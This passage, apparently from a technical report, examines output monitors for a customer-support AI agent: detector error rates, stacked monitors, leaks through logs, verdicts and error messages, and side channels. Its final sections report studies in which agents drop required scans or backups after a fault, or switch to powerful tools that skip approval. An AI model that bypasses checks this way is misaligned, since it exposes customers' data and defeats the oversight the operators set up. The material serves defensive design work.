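Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 30 more account numbers but withholds about 176 more good replies, or about six for each account number stopped. Lowering it further to 0.3 stops only six more account numbers and withholds another 294 good replies, or 49 for each. The right threshold for the company depends on how much worse an exposure is than a delay.

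A monitor's recall is the share of bad items it detects, and its precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags 190 bad drafts and 196 good ones, so its recall is 95% but its precision is only 49%. Even a fairly accurate monitor raises many false alarms when bad drafts are rare.

A detector's recall therefore means little unless its false positives are also reported. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) set each detector's threshold to meet a limit on false alarms over 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then compared how much personal data the detectors found. A company faces a similar choice, because customers will tolerate only so many replies delayed by false alarms.

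### How often detectors miss personal data

The 95% figure for the support agent's monitor is an assumption, but some tests support a similar figure. *CAPID* (2026) tested detectors on questions that people might ask a chatbot and found that GPT-4.1-mini had a recall of 94%. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports no leaks in 1,124 queries, but these came from the project's own test set.

Detectors of personal data miss more when the text is messy. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap: Robustness Risks in PII Detection Systems*, tested three detectors on 100 clean examples and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft that combines pattern rules with a model for names and places, found 90% of credit card numbers in the clean text and 70% in the messy text. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, found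 100% in the clean text and 54% in the messy text.

For some uses, the danger is smaller than Qwen's drop suggests. Qwen often found the card number but labelled it as a US social security number, which counted as a miss. A harness that redacts both kinds of number would still have removed it. But Zafar and Nowaczyk also counted a partial match as a success, and redacting only part of a number may leave enough to do harm.

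Presidio did much worse in *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test. Its recall for the most sensitive class of personal details was 7%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found 2% of details that the text mentioned only in part. Pattern rules work well for identifiers with a fixed format, such as the social security numbers in Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, all of which Presidio found, but many sensitive details have no fixed format.

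False positives vary just as much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that one version of Presidio had a recall of 75% but a precision of only 25% on transcripts of maths tutoring. It often mistook numbers in the maths for personal identifiers. The support agent's replies could cause similar false positives because they are full of order numbers, dates and prices.

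*PIIBench* (2026) reports even lower scores. It tested eight detectors on a combination of several datasets, and the best had an F1 score of 0.14. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Detectors had to match the exact start, end and type of each item, so one that redacted an extra word got no credit for that item, and 0.14 is therefore a poor estimate of how much data would leak. Still, the general-purpose and financial recognisers scored zero on account numbers, so a product that recognises names or companies may not recognise them at all.

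A detector's score on a test dataset also depends partly on the definitions used to label the data. Hsu and Berlin relabelled a popular dataset, AI4Privacy, using stricter written definitions. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, 59% to 86% of the items labelled in either version were labelled only in the original. One was a string of letters and digits labelled as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence suggested a passport. Two language models reviewed a sample of the removed labels, and their judgments matched the new definitions in 68% and 72% of cases.

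The support agent has this difficulty too, since a row of 12 digits might be an account number or a parcel's tracking code. Hsu and Berlin's detector labels digits as a bank account number only when it finds supporting context, such as a mention of banking. Even then, the monitor must work out whose account it is, and none of these scores measure whether it can.

If the detection rates in these tests applied to the support agent's 200 bad drafts, the daily misses would be:

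| Detector and test | Recall | Account numbers missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini on chatbot questions (*CAPID*) | 94% | 12 |
| Presidio on card numbers in clean text (Zafar and Nowaczyk) | 90% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the most sensitive details (*REDACT*) | 77% | 46 |
| Presidio on card numbers in messy text (Zafar and Nowaczyk) | 70% | 60 |
| Presidio on the most sensitive details (*REDACT*) | 7% | 186 |

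None of these tests used customer-support replies, and newer models may miss less. But Presidio's scores alone range from 7% to 90% in this table, so a company can't learn much about its own monitor from a published score. It would learn more by adding invented account numbers to a few hundred of its own drafts and running them through the monitor.

### How often monitors misjudge actions

Judging an action is often harder than finding a number because the same tool call can be right for one customer and wrong for another. *OSGuard* (2026) tested monitors for agents that operate a computer. One monitor, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions for the task, detected 48% of unsafe actions, and 77% of its flags were correct. DeAction, an existing monitor design that the researchers ran on the same model, detected only 21% of unsafe actions, though 82% of its flags were correct. Because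 both monitors used the same model, most of the difference must come from how their designers used it.

*StepGuard* reports that its monitor wrongly flagged 307 steps and missed 268 unsafe ones. In 79 of the false alarms, the context looked suspicious but the agent had handled it safely. In 47 of the misses, the monitor misunderstood what a tool does or failed to recognise malicious use of it. To catch some of the others, it would have had to connect what the user wanted, what the agent had permission to do and the combined effect of several steps. A monitor like this might block a support reply for mentioning a security breach, yet allow an email with an attachment that the agent took from the wrong customer's folder three steps earlier.

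A monitor can keep false alarms rare by looking for a narrower set of mistakes. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested checks for invalid arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary tool calls on 580 scenarios, 118 of them in customer service. The checks rescued 19.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The language model that scored the runs disagreed with human reviewers in four of 60 sampled cases, so the 0.5% may be imprecise. Most of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as not checking a calendar before booking a meeting, so the result is weak evidence about data exposure.

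### Missed detections compared with outages

A monitor that detects 95% of bad drafts lets ten account numbers through each day, ten times as many as a fail-open harness exposes when random outages affect 0.5% of drafts. To let only one through each day, the monitor would have to detect 99.5% of bad drafts, which is better than most of the results above.

Each additional percentage point of detection prevents the exposure of two account numbers a day. If outages are short and random, raising detection from 95% to 96% would therefore prevent more exposures than making the harness fail closed. But failing closed is often just a setting, while improving detection by a point may take months. Failing closed also protects against the misspelled model name that would expose all 200 numbers a day, so it still makes sense to do it first.

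Missed detections are also harder to find afterwards than outages. An outage produces errors that the harness could record, but a false negative looks the same in the log as a correct approval. If the monitor detects 95% of bad drafts and wrongly blocks 2% of good ones, it approves about 9,614 drafts a day, ten of which contain a stray account number. Somebody checking approved drafts at random would have to read about 960, on average, to find one of those ten.

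### Stacking monitors

One response to missed detections is to use several monitors and block a draft if any of them flags it. If two monitors each miss 5% of bad drafts and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them, and the company would expose one account number every two days. With five such monitors, it would expose one about every 44 years.

False positives grow at the same time. If five independent monitors each wrongly block 2% of good replies, the share that at least one of them blocks is:

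1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

The company would withhold about 942 good replies a day instead of 196.

The 44 years are not believable, because monitors tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 3% of bad drafts contain the account number in a form that none of the monitors recognises. Each monitor still misses 5% of bad drafts in total, but only its remaining mistakes are independent of the others:

| Number of monitors | Numbers missed per day, independent mistakes | Numbers missed per day, 3% shared weakness | Good replies withheld per day, independent mistakes |
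|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 196 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 388 |
| 5 | 0.00006 | 6.0 | 942 |

With the shared weakness, adding a second monitor prevents about four exposures a day, and adding three more prevents almost none. If the monitors also share their false positives, the company withholds fewer than 942 good replies, but at least the 196 that one monitor withholds alone.

In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, Presidio and spaCy, another open-source tool, both found 72.5% of places in clean text and 45.7% in messy text. The results match because Presidio uses spaCy by default to find names and places. A company that ran both would therefore get no extra protection for names and places. Two language-model judges may also share a weakness if they use the same underlying model.

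Monitors that work differently should miss fewer of the same problems. Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend combining pattern rules with learned models because the two fail on different things. Verma and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.456) between the scores of RAIL Guard's fast mode, which uses small classifiers and simple rules, and those of its slower language-model judge. That suggests the modes pick up different problems, but it doesn't show how many unsafe items both would miss. To learn that, a company has to run its monitors on the same bad drafts and count the ones that all of them allow.

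The rule for combining monitors' verdicts also affects how much they miss. Hsu and Berlin suggest running their small detector on all traffic first, so that slower and more expensive monitors check only what it flags. This saves money and can remove false positives, but the later monitors never check what the first one missed. If the support agent's harness blocks a draft only when two independent monitors both flag it, false positives fall from 196 a day to about four, but missed account numbers rise from ten to nearly 20.

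Monitors at the same point in the harness miss any data that doesn't pass through that point. If five monitors all read only the final reply, none of them sees an account number sent through the email tool. Moving one of them to that tool would probably protect more data than adding a sixth monitor on the reply.

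## When the monitor itself discloses the data

The support agent's monitor has to read every draft, and probably customer records as well, so it handles at least as much protected data as the agent does. That data can leak through anything the monitor stores or sends, even if every verdict is right.

A monitor can even expose data that would have been safe without it. Suppose 30% of the agent's 9,800 good drafts contain the customer's own account number. Sending those exposes nothing, because customers may see their own numbers. But if the monitor copies every draft into a log that outside contractors can open, it exposes those 2,940 numbers a day as well as the 200 stray ones. Without the monitor, the company would expose only the 200.

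### Logs and traces

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists inserting sensitive information into a log file as CWE-532. This mistake is easy to make with a monitor because developers most want to log the drafts it blocked, since somebody usually has to read the text to tell whether a block was right.

A log of blocked drafts also contains a much higher proportion of sensitive data than ordinary traffic. Of the 386 drafts that the support agent's monitor blocks each day, 190 contain a stray account number. If the company keeps each day's drafts for 90 days, the log will hold 17,100 account numbers.

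Redaction often changes only the copy that the model or the user receives. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* explains that Bedrock Guardrails can replace an email address with `{EMAIL}`, but only in text going to or from the model. If the customer has switched on logging of model calls, the log's `input` field always contains the original, unredacted request. To mask data in the log, AWS directs customers to a separate feature in its logging service. Prowler, which makes cloud security software, found that when a guardrail blocked a message, the log still kept both the user's input and the model's response in clear text.

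A developer who tests Bedrock with a made-up card number could therefore see it blocked correctly while the log still stores the number. This isn't an exposure if only authorised staff can read the log, but companies often copy logs into debugging tools and backups, or send them to outside services that collect traces (step-by-step records of an agent's run).

Breaches of such vendors do happen. TechRadar's *I'm a cybersecurity professional, here's why I'm preparing* describes one at an outside analytics company that OpenAI used. It exposed the names, email addresses and browser details of some of OpenAI's API users. A breach at a vendor that stored full agent traces could have exposed much more, including prompts.

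### Details returned with the verdict

A bare "block" isn't much use to a developer, so many monitors also return what they found. When Bedrock's filter masks an email address in a reply, the `match` field in the accompanying trace still contains the real address. AWS says this is "by design", so that the application can use the result for its own logic.

The support agent's harness needs the actual digits to check whether an account number belongs to the current customer. But if it then saves the whole verdict to a log, or sends it to the customer's browser along with the masked reply, it discloses the number.

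Language-model judges can disclose data in their explanations. In *Kairos*, the component that rules on held actions justifies each decision, and the justification serves as both a notice to the agent and a record. The component mostly reads material from the agent's own run, so its justifications may contain little that is new to the agent.

A monitor that looks up who owns an account number is riskier. If it explains a block with "This number belongs to Maria Lopez, whose account is in arrears", the agent now has a name and a debt that weren't in its draft, and it may mention both in its next reply.

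*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) avoids this by limiting its checker to two answers, SAFE or BLOCKED. The checker receives the protected records and the proposed output. It can still make mistakes, but it cannot quote a record.

### Error messages

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists error messages that contain sensitive information as CWE-209. Suppose a judge quotes part of the draft in a reply that isn't valid JSON. Many parsers include the text they couldn't read in the exception they raise. If the handler then prints the exception in the chat window, the customer sees part of the draft before the monitor has finished checking it. A stack trace lists the functions that were running when the error occurred, and can also include the values passed to them.

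Some monitoring software passes such exceptions to the developer. Mend, for example, includes the original exception in the result of a failed check. AegisAgent, a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls, withholds them. If its database fails during a check, the gateway denies the call and sends only a general server error to the agent's side. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* cites CWE-209 as the reason for withholding the details. The server logs them, so the company still has to keep protected data out of the log or restrict who can read it.

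Error text can also travel between companies. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that researchers at Dragos, a security company, used nested error messages and image downloads to map about 2,000 routes that AI prompts took from one company to the next. A nested message includes errors from systems further along the chain, so a system that forwards it unedited reveals something about the systems behind it. The article is a second-hand account, so the figure is uncertain, but the method is plausible.

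### Copies sent to an outside checker

A company that buys monitoring as a service sends every item to an outside provider before it gets a verdict. This isn't an exposure if the provider is authorised to process the data, but the company then depends on how well the provider protects its copies.

The Dragos researchers gathered some of the best evidence on how data can leak, although they tested companies that host AI models, not monitoring services. From July to November 2026, HD Moore and his colleagues sent nearly two million prompts containing bait, such as unique web links and working keys to empty AWS accounts. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which is based on an Ars Technica article, reports that they put each piece of bait in only one request to one provider. If anyone used a key or opened a link, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked.

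At least three hosting providers exposed data, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. In the worst case, attackers stole a couple of hundred AWS keys and tested some of them within hours. Several resellers could also read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging.

The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so Moore concluded that the attackers were copying data at the entry point. An outside checker has the same weakness because it must receive an item before it can refuse it, and even a correct refusal does not protect the copy it received.

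Privacy settings didn't reliably help either. For more than half of the requests to a Chinese AI laboratory's models, Moore recorded visits to the secret links from the laboratory's systems. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention", a setting meant to stop providers from storing prompts. In *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, Constantin (2026) quotes a remark that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

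The test prompts had gone through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the company removed three providers and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. The company reported no breach of its own systems.

ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* both identify the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* disagrees, saying that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them. All three companies did disclose incidents, and ENTER.CO summarises what they said:

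- At Together AI, a coding agent exposed a credential, and somebody used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- At Phala, an attacker broke into a server that processed requests on 21 and 22 October, and may have had access until 8 November.
- At Novita, a routing mistake sent some requests to another AI company from 28 May to 11 November.

A monitoring service could suffer any of these, since it receives the same kind of text and may also store samples. The experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

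Running the monitor in-house removes the outside copy, but it can concentrate the risk. Many companies pass all their agents' model requests through one gateway and check them there. This helps to close unmonitored paths, but a single break-in can then reach everything. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports that security researchers at Check Point found two critical flaws in LiteLLM, one such gateway. One flaw let a user with minimal access take over the gateway, and the other could redirect its requests to an attacker's server. LiteLLM has fixed both, and Cybernews doesn't report that anyone used them to steal data. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* says that such a gateway may hold keys for every model provider it uses, so an intruder could go well beyond the gateway.

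### Checking encrypted text

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes a guardrail that never sees readable text. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted data without decrypting them. The server calculates an encrypted verdict g, which is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Since the server can't read g either, it has to apply the verdict by blending the model's answer with a prepared refusal, token by token:

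response = g × answer + (1 − g) × refusal + noise

If g were exactly 0, the answer would disappear. In an example from the paper, however, a value of 0.01 remains at the position of the suppressed token. The user's program picks the largest value and displays the refusal, but the 0.01 still reveals which token the guardrail removed. The noise term is meant to hide this remaining value.

This is an unusually literal case of a refusal that contains what it refuses. Ordinary refusals reveal less, but they do reveal something.

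### How much one verdict can reveal

Information theory uses bits to measure how much an observer learns. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An observer who sees only "allow" or "block" learns at most one bit per verdict on average, because the verdict can separate the possibilities into only two groups.

A secret with N equally likely values contains log₂ N bits:

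| Secret | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person is a patient | 2 | 1 |
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Random six-digit code | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| Random 12-digit account number | 1,000,000,000,000 | 39.9 |

One verdict can't normally reveal a six-digit code. But if a filter blocks only text that contains the exact code, blocking a random guess would confirm all six digits. That would happen once in a million guesses, so the average verdict would carry only about 0.00002 bits.

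Most real filters reveal far less than one bit per verdict. Blocks are usually rare, so the observer could have predicted most of the verdicts. Filter mistakes reduce the information further, as does the fact that the same refusal can have many causes.

The support agent's monitor blocks 3.86% of drafts, so each verdict carries about 0.24 bits of information on average. Because the monitor makes mistakes, only about 0.09 of those bits concern whether the draft contained another customer's account number. A customer who learns that the monitor blocked a draft can raise their estimate of the probability that it contained such a number from 2% to 49%, but learns nothing about the number's digits.

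The limit is much less reassuring when the secret is a yes or a no. Suppose someone asks a hospital's agent whether a neighbour is a patient. If the agent answers "I have no record of that person" for people who aren't patients, but the monitor visibly blocks its answer for those who are, a single block reveals that the neighbour is a patient. This happens even though the monitor was right to block the answer, which would have confirmed the same thing.

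More detailed refusals raise the limit on how much each response can disclose. With eight distinguishable messages, a response can carry up to three bits. AegisAgent returns different reasons for an expired approval, an unknown tool and a frozen agent. These reasons mostly describe the state of the system, so they probably reveal little about protected data. A message such as "blocked: contains a diagnosis" would reveal much more. Delays can also reveal information, for example if the monitor takes noticeably longer to check replies that contain medical details.

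### Filters that depend on hidden data

Small leaks can add up if many verdicts depend on the same secret. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed this for several components that developers had added to AI systems, some to protect privacy. One was a filter that stopped a language model from repeating its training data word for word.

The filter had to compare each output with the training data, so outsiders could learn about those data by observing how the filter behaved. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to infer that GitHub had last collected training data for Copilot, its coding assistant, in October 2021. With a publicly available model, they recovered hundreds of private cryptographic keys from the training data. They could infer the keys from the filter's behaviour even if the model hadn't memorised them.

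They also found that filters that combine information from several users can reveal one user's queries to another. A monitor that looks for abuse across all of a company's customers might have this problem.

These experiments concerned training data and systems from 2023, so they don't measure the current risk to an agent's drafts. But the problem persists. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) found that two of the three models tested behaved differently when part of a secret was present.

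For the support agent, the risk depends on which records the monitor checks. One possible rule blocks every 12-digit number except the current customer's own, so a block doesn't reveal whether a number belongs to anyone. However, this rule would also block many parcel tracking codes. The company could avoid those false alarms by blocking only numbers that appear in its full customer list, but then each block would confirm that a number belongs to somebody.

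A filter can be worth keeping even if it creates a side channel. Debenedetti and colleagues recommended that developers keep removing duplicates from training data, even though this creates a side channel, because leaving them in is a bigger privacy risk. Most output monitors are probably worth keeping for the same reason. Without one, the support agent would send the account numbers directly.

### Errors that depend on a secret

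An exception can reveal a secret even if the error message is blank. Suppose a bank's agent handles transfers with this code:

```
try:
    if customer.under_investigation:
        notify(investigator)
    reply = "Your transfer is on its way."
except error:
    reply = "Something went wrong."
```

If the notification service is down, only customers under investigation receive the second reply. Neither reply contains protected data, so a monitor that reads them will correctly allow both. But a customer who knows how the program works can tell from the error that the bank is investigating them.

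Researchers have studied this problem for decades as information-flow control. An information-flow control system gives each value a security label and lets information move only where the labels permit (*SPA*, 2026). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary access control, which decides whether an agent may use a resource but does not track the data afterwards. Copying an account number into an email is an explicit flow. The bank's error is an implicit flow, because the secret affects which path the program takes but does not appear in the output.

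*All Your IFCException Are Belong To Us* (Hriţcu, Greenberg and colleagues, 2013) examines what an information-flow control system should do when it detects a forbidden flow. Many existing designs shut down the whole program. This protected the data, but it let a malicious or confused client stop a server by sending it secret values that it would then try to return. The paper calls these inputs "poison pills".

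Hriţcu and colleagues showed that secrets can leak in two ways under the natural repair, which is to raise an exception, catch it and carry on with the next request. If a value's label depends on a secret, whether the exception occurs reveals the secret. An exception can also make execution jump from code that handles secrets to code that handles public data, as it does in the bank's program.

In the solution by Hriţcu and colleagues, the programmer chooses the label of a result before the program looks at any secret. If an error occurs while the result is being computed, it stays inside the result as a "delayed exception" instead of interrupting the rest of the program.

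In the bank's case, the program would mark `reply` as secret before checking for an investigation. If the notification failed, the error would become part of that secret value. The harness would then block `reply` for every customer, under investigation or not, so the block would reveal nothing. Separate code that does not use the investigation status could send a fixed acknowledgement instead.

Hriţcu and colleagues proved that their two versions of this design satisfy non-interference, meaning that secret inputs don't affect public outputs. The proof doesn't cover whether the program finishes, so a program that hangs only for customers under investigation could still reveal who is under investigation.

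Later work extended these ideas to a simpler kind of labelling. *Flexible dynamic information flow control in the presence of exceptions* (2017) describes LIO, which keeps a single label for everything in a computation's context and raises that label whenever the program reads something sensitive. A single label suits language models fairly well, because it's hard to tell which parts of a model's context influenced its reply.

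### Information-flow control in agents

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), combines the labels of everything the agent's planning model has read and checks them before a tool call. This can block direct flows of secret data, but someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may still learn a limited amount about that data from the agent's decisions.

The paper accepts this leak because preventing it would make agents much less useful. Once the support agent had used a tool that might return secret data, it would be barred from almost every tool whose effects outsiders can see. It couldn't even search public help pages after opening a customer's record, since the decision to search might depend on the record.

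*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) treats such leaks as more serious. It argues that a program can leak data efficiently through the path it takes, especially where data and instructions are interchangeable, as they often are for a language model. It proves non-interference for every agent written in its own small programming language. Like the 2013 proof, this one doesn't cover whether a program finishes. It also doesn't answer the objection about usefulness, because proving that an agent keeps secrets doesn't show that it can still do its job.

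Errors are a particular problem in CaMeL, an agent design that Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025. CaMeL uses one language model to plan from the user's request and another to read untrusted content. It labels each value with its origin and permitted uses, and checks those labels before each tool call. The plans run in a restricted form of Python, so they can raise exceptions.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that if an error occurs only when a secret meets some condition, whether the error occurs leaks one bit about the secret each time the program runs. They suggest treating errors as ordinary results and making both outcomes follow the same steps in the same time. They didn't test this, and their reference list is unreliable (the entry for CaMeL names a different paper). But their argument about errors follows from how programs work, so it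 doesn't depend on their citations.

Agent developers have also run into an old problem with systems whose only response is to stop. In many designs, the agent's context collects more restrictions with everything it reads, until the harness refuses nearly every action. *APPA* (2026) gives the agent ways to recover under the policy instead of stopping outright. No attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs with the protection on, and utility was between 64.2% and 91%. The tests judged outcomes by the state of the simulated systems, so they probably wouldn't have detected information that an observer could infer from a refusal.

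*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses labels that estimate how much information an output carries about the protected data. In principle, a harness could use these labels to allow a refusal that leaks a fraction of a bit and stop a reply that leaks 40 bits. Estimating those amounts for free text would be difficult.

### When failing closed is itself a signal

When a fail-closed harness stops a draft, the customer can often see that something was stopped. If an outage is stopping every draft, this reveals nothing about any particular one. But if the monitor mostly times out on long drafts that quote old tickets, a holding message is weak evidence that the draft contained someone else's details.

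For account numbers, the signal reveals little. The customer might suspect that the draft contained a stray number, but that is far better than receiving all 12 digits, so failing open to hide the signal would make no sense.

When a secret is a yes-or-no fact, a refusal can do as much harm as the answer. The hospital's agent should therefore refuse every question about whether a named person is a patient, including questions about people the hospital has never treated. The refusal then depends on the question rather than the record, just as the bank's refusal no longer depended on the investigation. However, the agent also turns away people with harmless questions.

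Vague refusals can also make an agent less effective. In tests of LeanGuard, agents completed slightly fewer tasks when the monitor's refusals didn't identify which rule had failed. A harness can give the agent the reason and show the customer a fixed message, but once the reason is in the agent's context, the agent may repeat it to the customer.

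## When the agent works around a failed check

When a check fails in ordinary software, the code determines what happens next. An upload program that can't reach its scanner either stops or continues, and anyone can find out which by reading the error handler. In an agent, the model reads the error and makes a new plan, which may differ between runs and can finish the task by a route that has no check.

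Suppose the support agent also writes a weekly report on open tickets and uploads it to a supplier's website. Its instructions say to scan the report for account numbers and confirm that the supplier is allowed to have it before uploading it. One week the scanner is down. The agent might try again, use another scanner, or stop and tell somebody. It might also upload the report unscanned, which does what the user asked but exposes any account numbers in the report to the supplier.

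The agent can work around a failed check only if it is responsible for calling the scanner, or if the harness checks one upload tool but not another. A fail-closed harness that runs the scan itself before every upload prevents this.

Agents do find workarounds in practice. In one case, coding agents put screenshots in public repositories when they couldn't upload them directly, although no check had failed.

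### How often agents drop the protection

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents lose a required protection after a fault. They wrote 12 task templates, four each for changing files, uploading files and querying databases. Each template required a protection, such as a backup before a change, a scan before an upload, or a check of access rights before a query. The agents called working tools and read these procedures from Skills, which are written instructions for a type of task.

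Seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba ran each template three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 756 runs. The researchers judged each run by the files, uploads and queries it produced and ignored the agent's account of what it had done.

| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Unprotected for any reason | Lost protection after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | – |
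| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Faults in the protection service | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

Part of the gap between 9 and 41 comes from how often the agents in each condition ran into a fault. But the faults did harm, and the harm was hard to see because 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault still completed the task. A company that judges its agent by completed tasks would count those 39 runs as successes.

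The first row of the table is at least as worrying, because the agents skipped the protection in a third of runs even when nothing was broken. If a company's agent uploaded 1,000 reports and the scanner failed during five of them, then at the study's average rates, faults would cause about one unprotected upload. The agent would send more than 300 others unprotected for reasons unrelated to any fault. For anyone who relies on written instructions alone, this is probably a more pressing concern than outages.

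The averages combine very different results from individual models. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with a failing protection service. GPT-4.1 mini never lost protection after a fault, but only because it so often worked without any. It was unprotected from the start in 25 of 36 runs and never completed a task with the protection in place. For Qwen Plus, a failing protection service raised the share of unprotected runs by 58 percentage points.

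Of the 41 downgrades with a failing protection service, 15 uploads and 18 database queries could expose data. The other eight involved files, where what was missing was a backup, which doesn't expose data.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related behavior, in which agents switch to more powerful tools after ordinary ones fail. The study gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, such as a tool that writes directly to a database. Any of the six could do the job, but the first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five tasks. In 13 tasks it switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two.

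Some of the powerful tools skipped validation or approval, which is close to working around a check. In the tasks built around these tools, models used a powerful tool too early in between 0.9% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 87.1% (Qwen3-8B). Safety training didn't reliably help. After one small Qwen model was trained to refuse harmful requests, it behaved far less harmfully on a standard test, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

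### Telling the agent that the check failed

Perhaps the agents misunderstood the error and thought the check had passed. Ma and colleagues tested this in a second study, with four models and 1,296 runs. They varied how the protection service described its failure:

| Status the agent received | Runs that lost protection after a fault |
|---|---|
| Failed | 43 of 143 |
| Incomplete | 44 of 143 |
| Unknown | 48 of 142 |

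A plain statement of failure therefore made little difference. In some conditions the agent could also verify a signed record of whether the protection was in place. This helped DeepSeek Flash, whose unprotected runs fell from six out of 36 to none when the status was unknown, but it didn't help GPT-4o mini. In 68 runs, agents received authentic notice that the protection was missing and still planned the unprotected operation.

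DeepSeek V4 Pro lost protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such increase.

In every downgrade, the model had produced a new response after receiving notice of the failure, so none came from a tool call it had already sent. This is good evidence that the model drops the protection when it replans.

### What the experiment can't show

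In their threat model, Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who can temporarily make a protection service fail but can't change the user's request, the Skills, the tools or the evidence. The finding also matters without an attacker, because services sometimes fail on their own and the agent receives the same error either way.

A simulated environment can't show how often real scanners fail while the upload service stays up. The researchers also left the unprotected route open to see what agents do when only instructions prohibit using it. A real company may have a second filter, an upload service that refuses unscanned files, or a person watching. The 16.5% therefore measures how these models behave when they have the opportunity, not the share of outages that lead to a leak.

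The results also depend on the models tested. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and the study included no model from Anthropic or Google. Newer models may follow the procedure more reliably. But DeepSeek Flash had a perfect record under targeted faults in the first study and still lost protection in some runs of the second, so a good result under one set of faults doesn't guarantee a good result under another.

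### ARGUS

Ma and colleagues' remedy is ARGUS, a layer in the harness that lets the agent change its plan but not the conditions on what the plan does. For the weekly report, it would work like this:

1. **Obligations apart from the plan.** The company's rules require a scan and an authorisation for any upload, whichever tool or Skill the agent uses. If the scanner fails after the agent has obtained authorisation, the authorisation stays valid and the scan remains outstanding. ARGUS tells the agent what is missing.
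2. **Evidence tied to the exact resource.** The record of a scan names the user, the file, the destination and a digest, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the agent edits the report after the scan, the digest no longer matches and the report needs a new scan. Merely calling the scanner proves nothing, since the call may have failed.
3. **A recheck at the moment of effect.** Just before the upload, ARGUS looks again at the file, the evidence and the permissions. This limits the risk of acting on a stale verdict, and it applies to every registered upload tool, so switching tools doesn't avoid it.

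The agent can also submit a replacement plan, which ARGUS first tries out on copies of the files. A plan that copies a file before changing it would pass, because the copy preserves the original. The plan would fail if it made the copy after the change, even though the two steps are the same and still produce a backup.

In a third test, four models ran the 12 templates with and without faults, for 864 runs in all. In the faulty runs, the first three calls to the main protection service failed. One third of the runs had no enforcement, one third had a gate that blocked unprotected operations, and one third had the same gate plus guidance on how to meet the missing requirement.

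The researchers counted 97 violations in the runs without enforcement and none in the 576 runs scheduled with a gate. A gate that checks every sensitive operation should let no violations through, so this result shows only that the gate worked on the operations it covered. ARGUS doesn't protect tools that bypass it.

The effect on completed tasks is more informative. Without enforcement, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 of its faulty runs, but only 19 with the protection in place. Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36, only seven of them protected. Blocking prevented the unprotected completions but left some models stuck, and guidance got some of them moving again:

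| Model, with a failing protection service | Safe completions with blocking alone | Safe completions with guidance added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 | 21 of 33 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 | 35 of 35 |

The gain for GPT-4o mini could be chance, because its confidence interval reaches zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly everything under blocking alone, and Qwen Plus gained little from guidance. The agents had the same tools in all three arrangements, and ARGUS accepted only 23 replacement plans in the test. Most of the benefit therefore came from clear feedback, and a company could probably get much of it without building the part that tries out plans.

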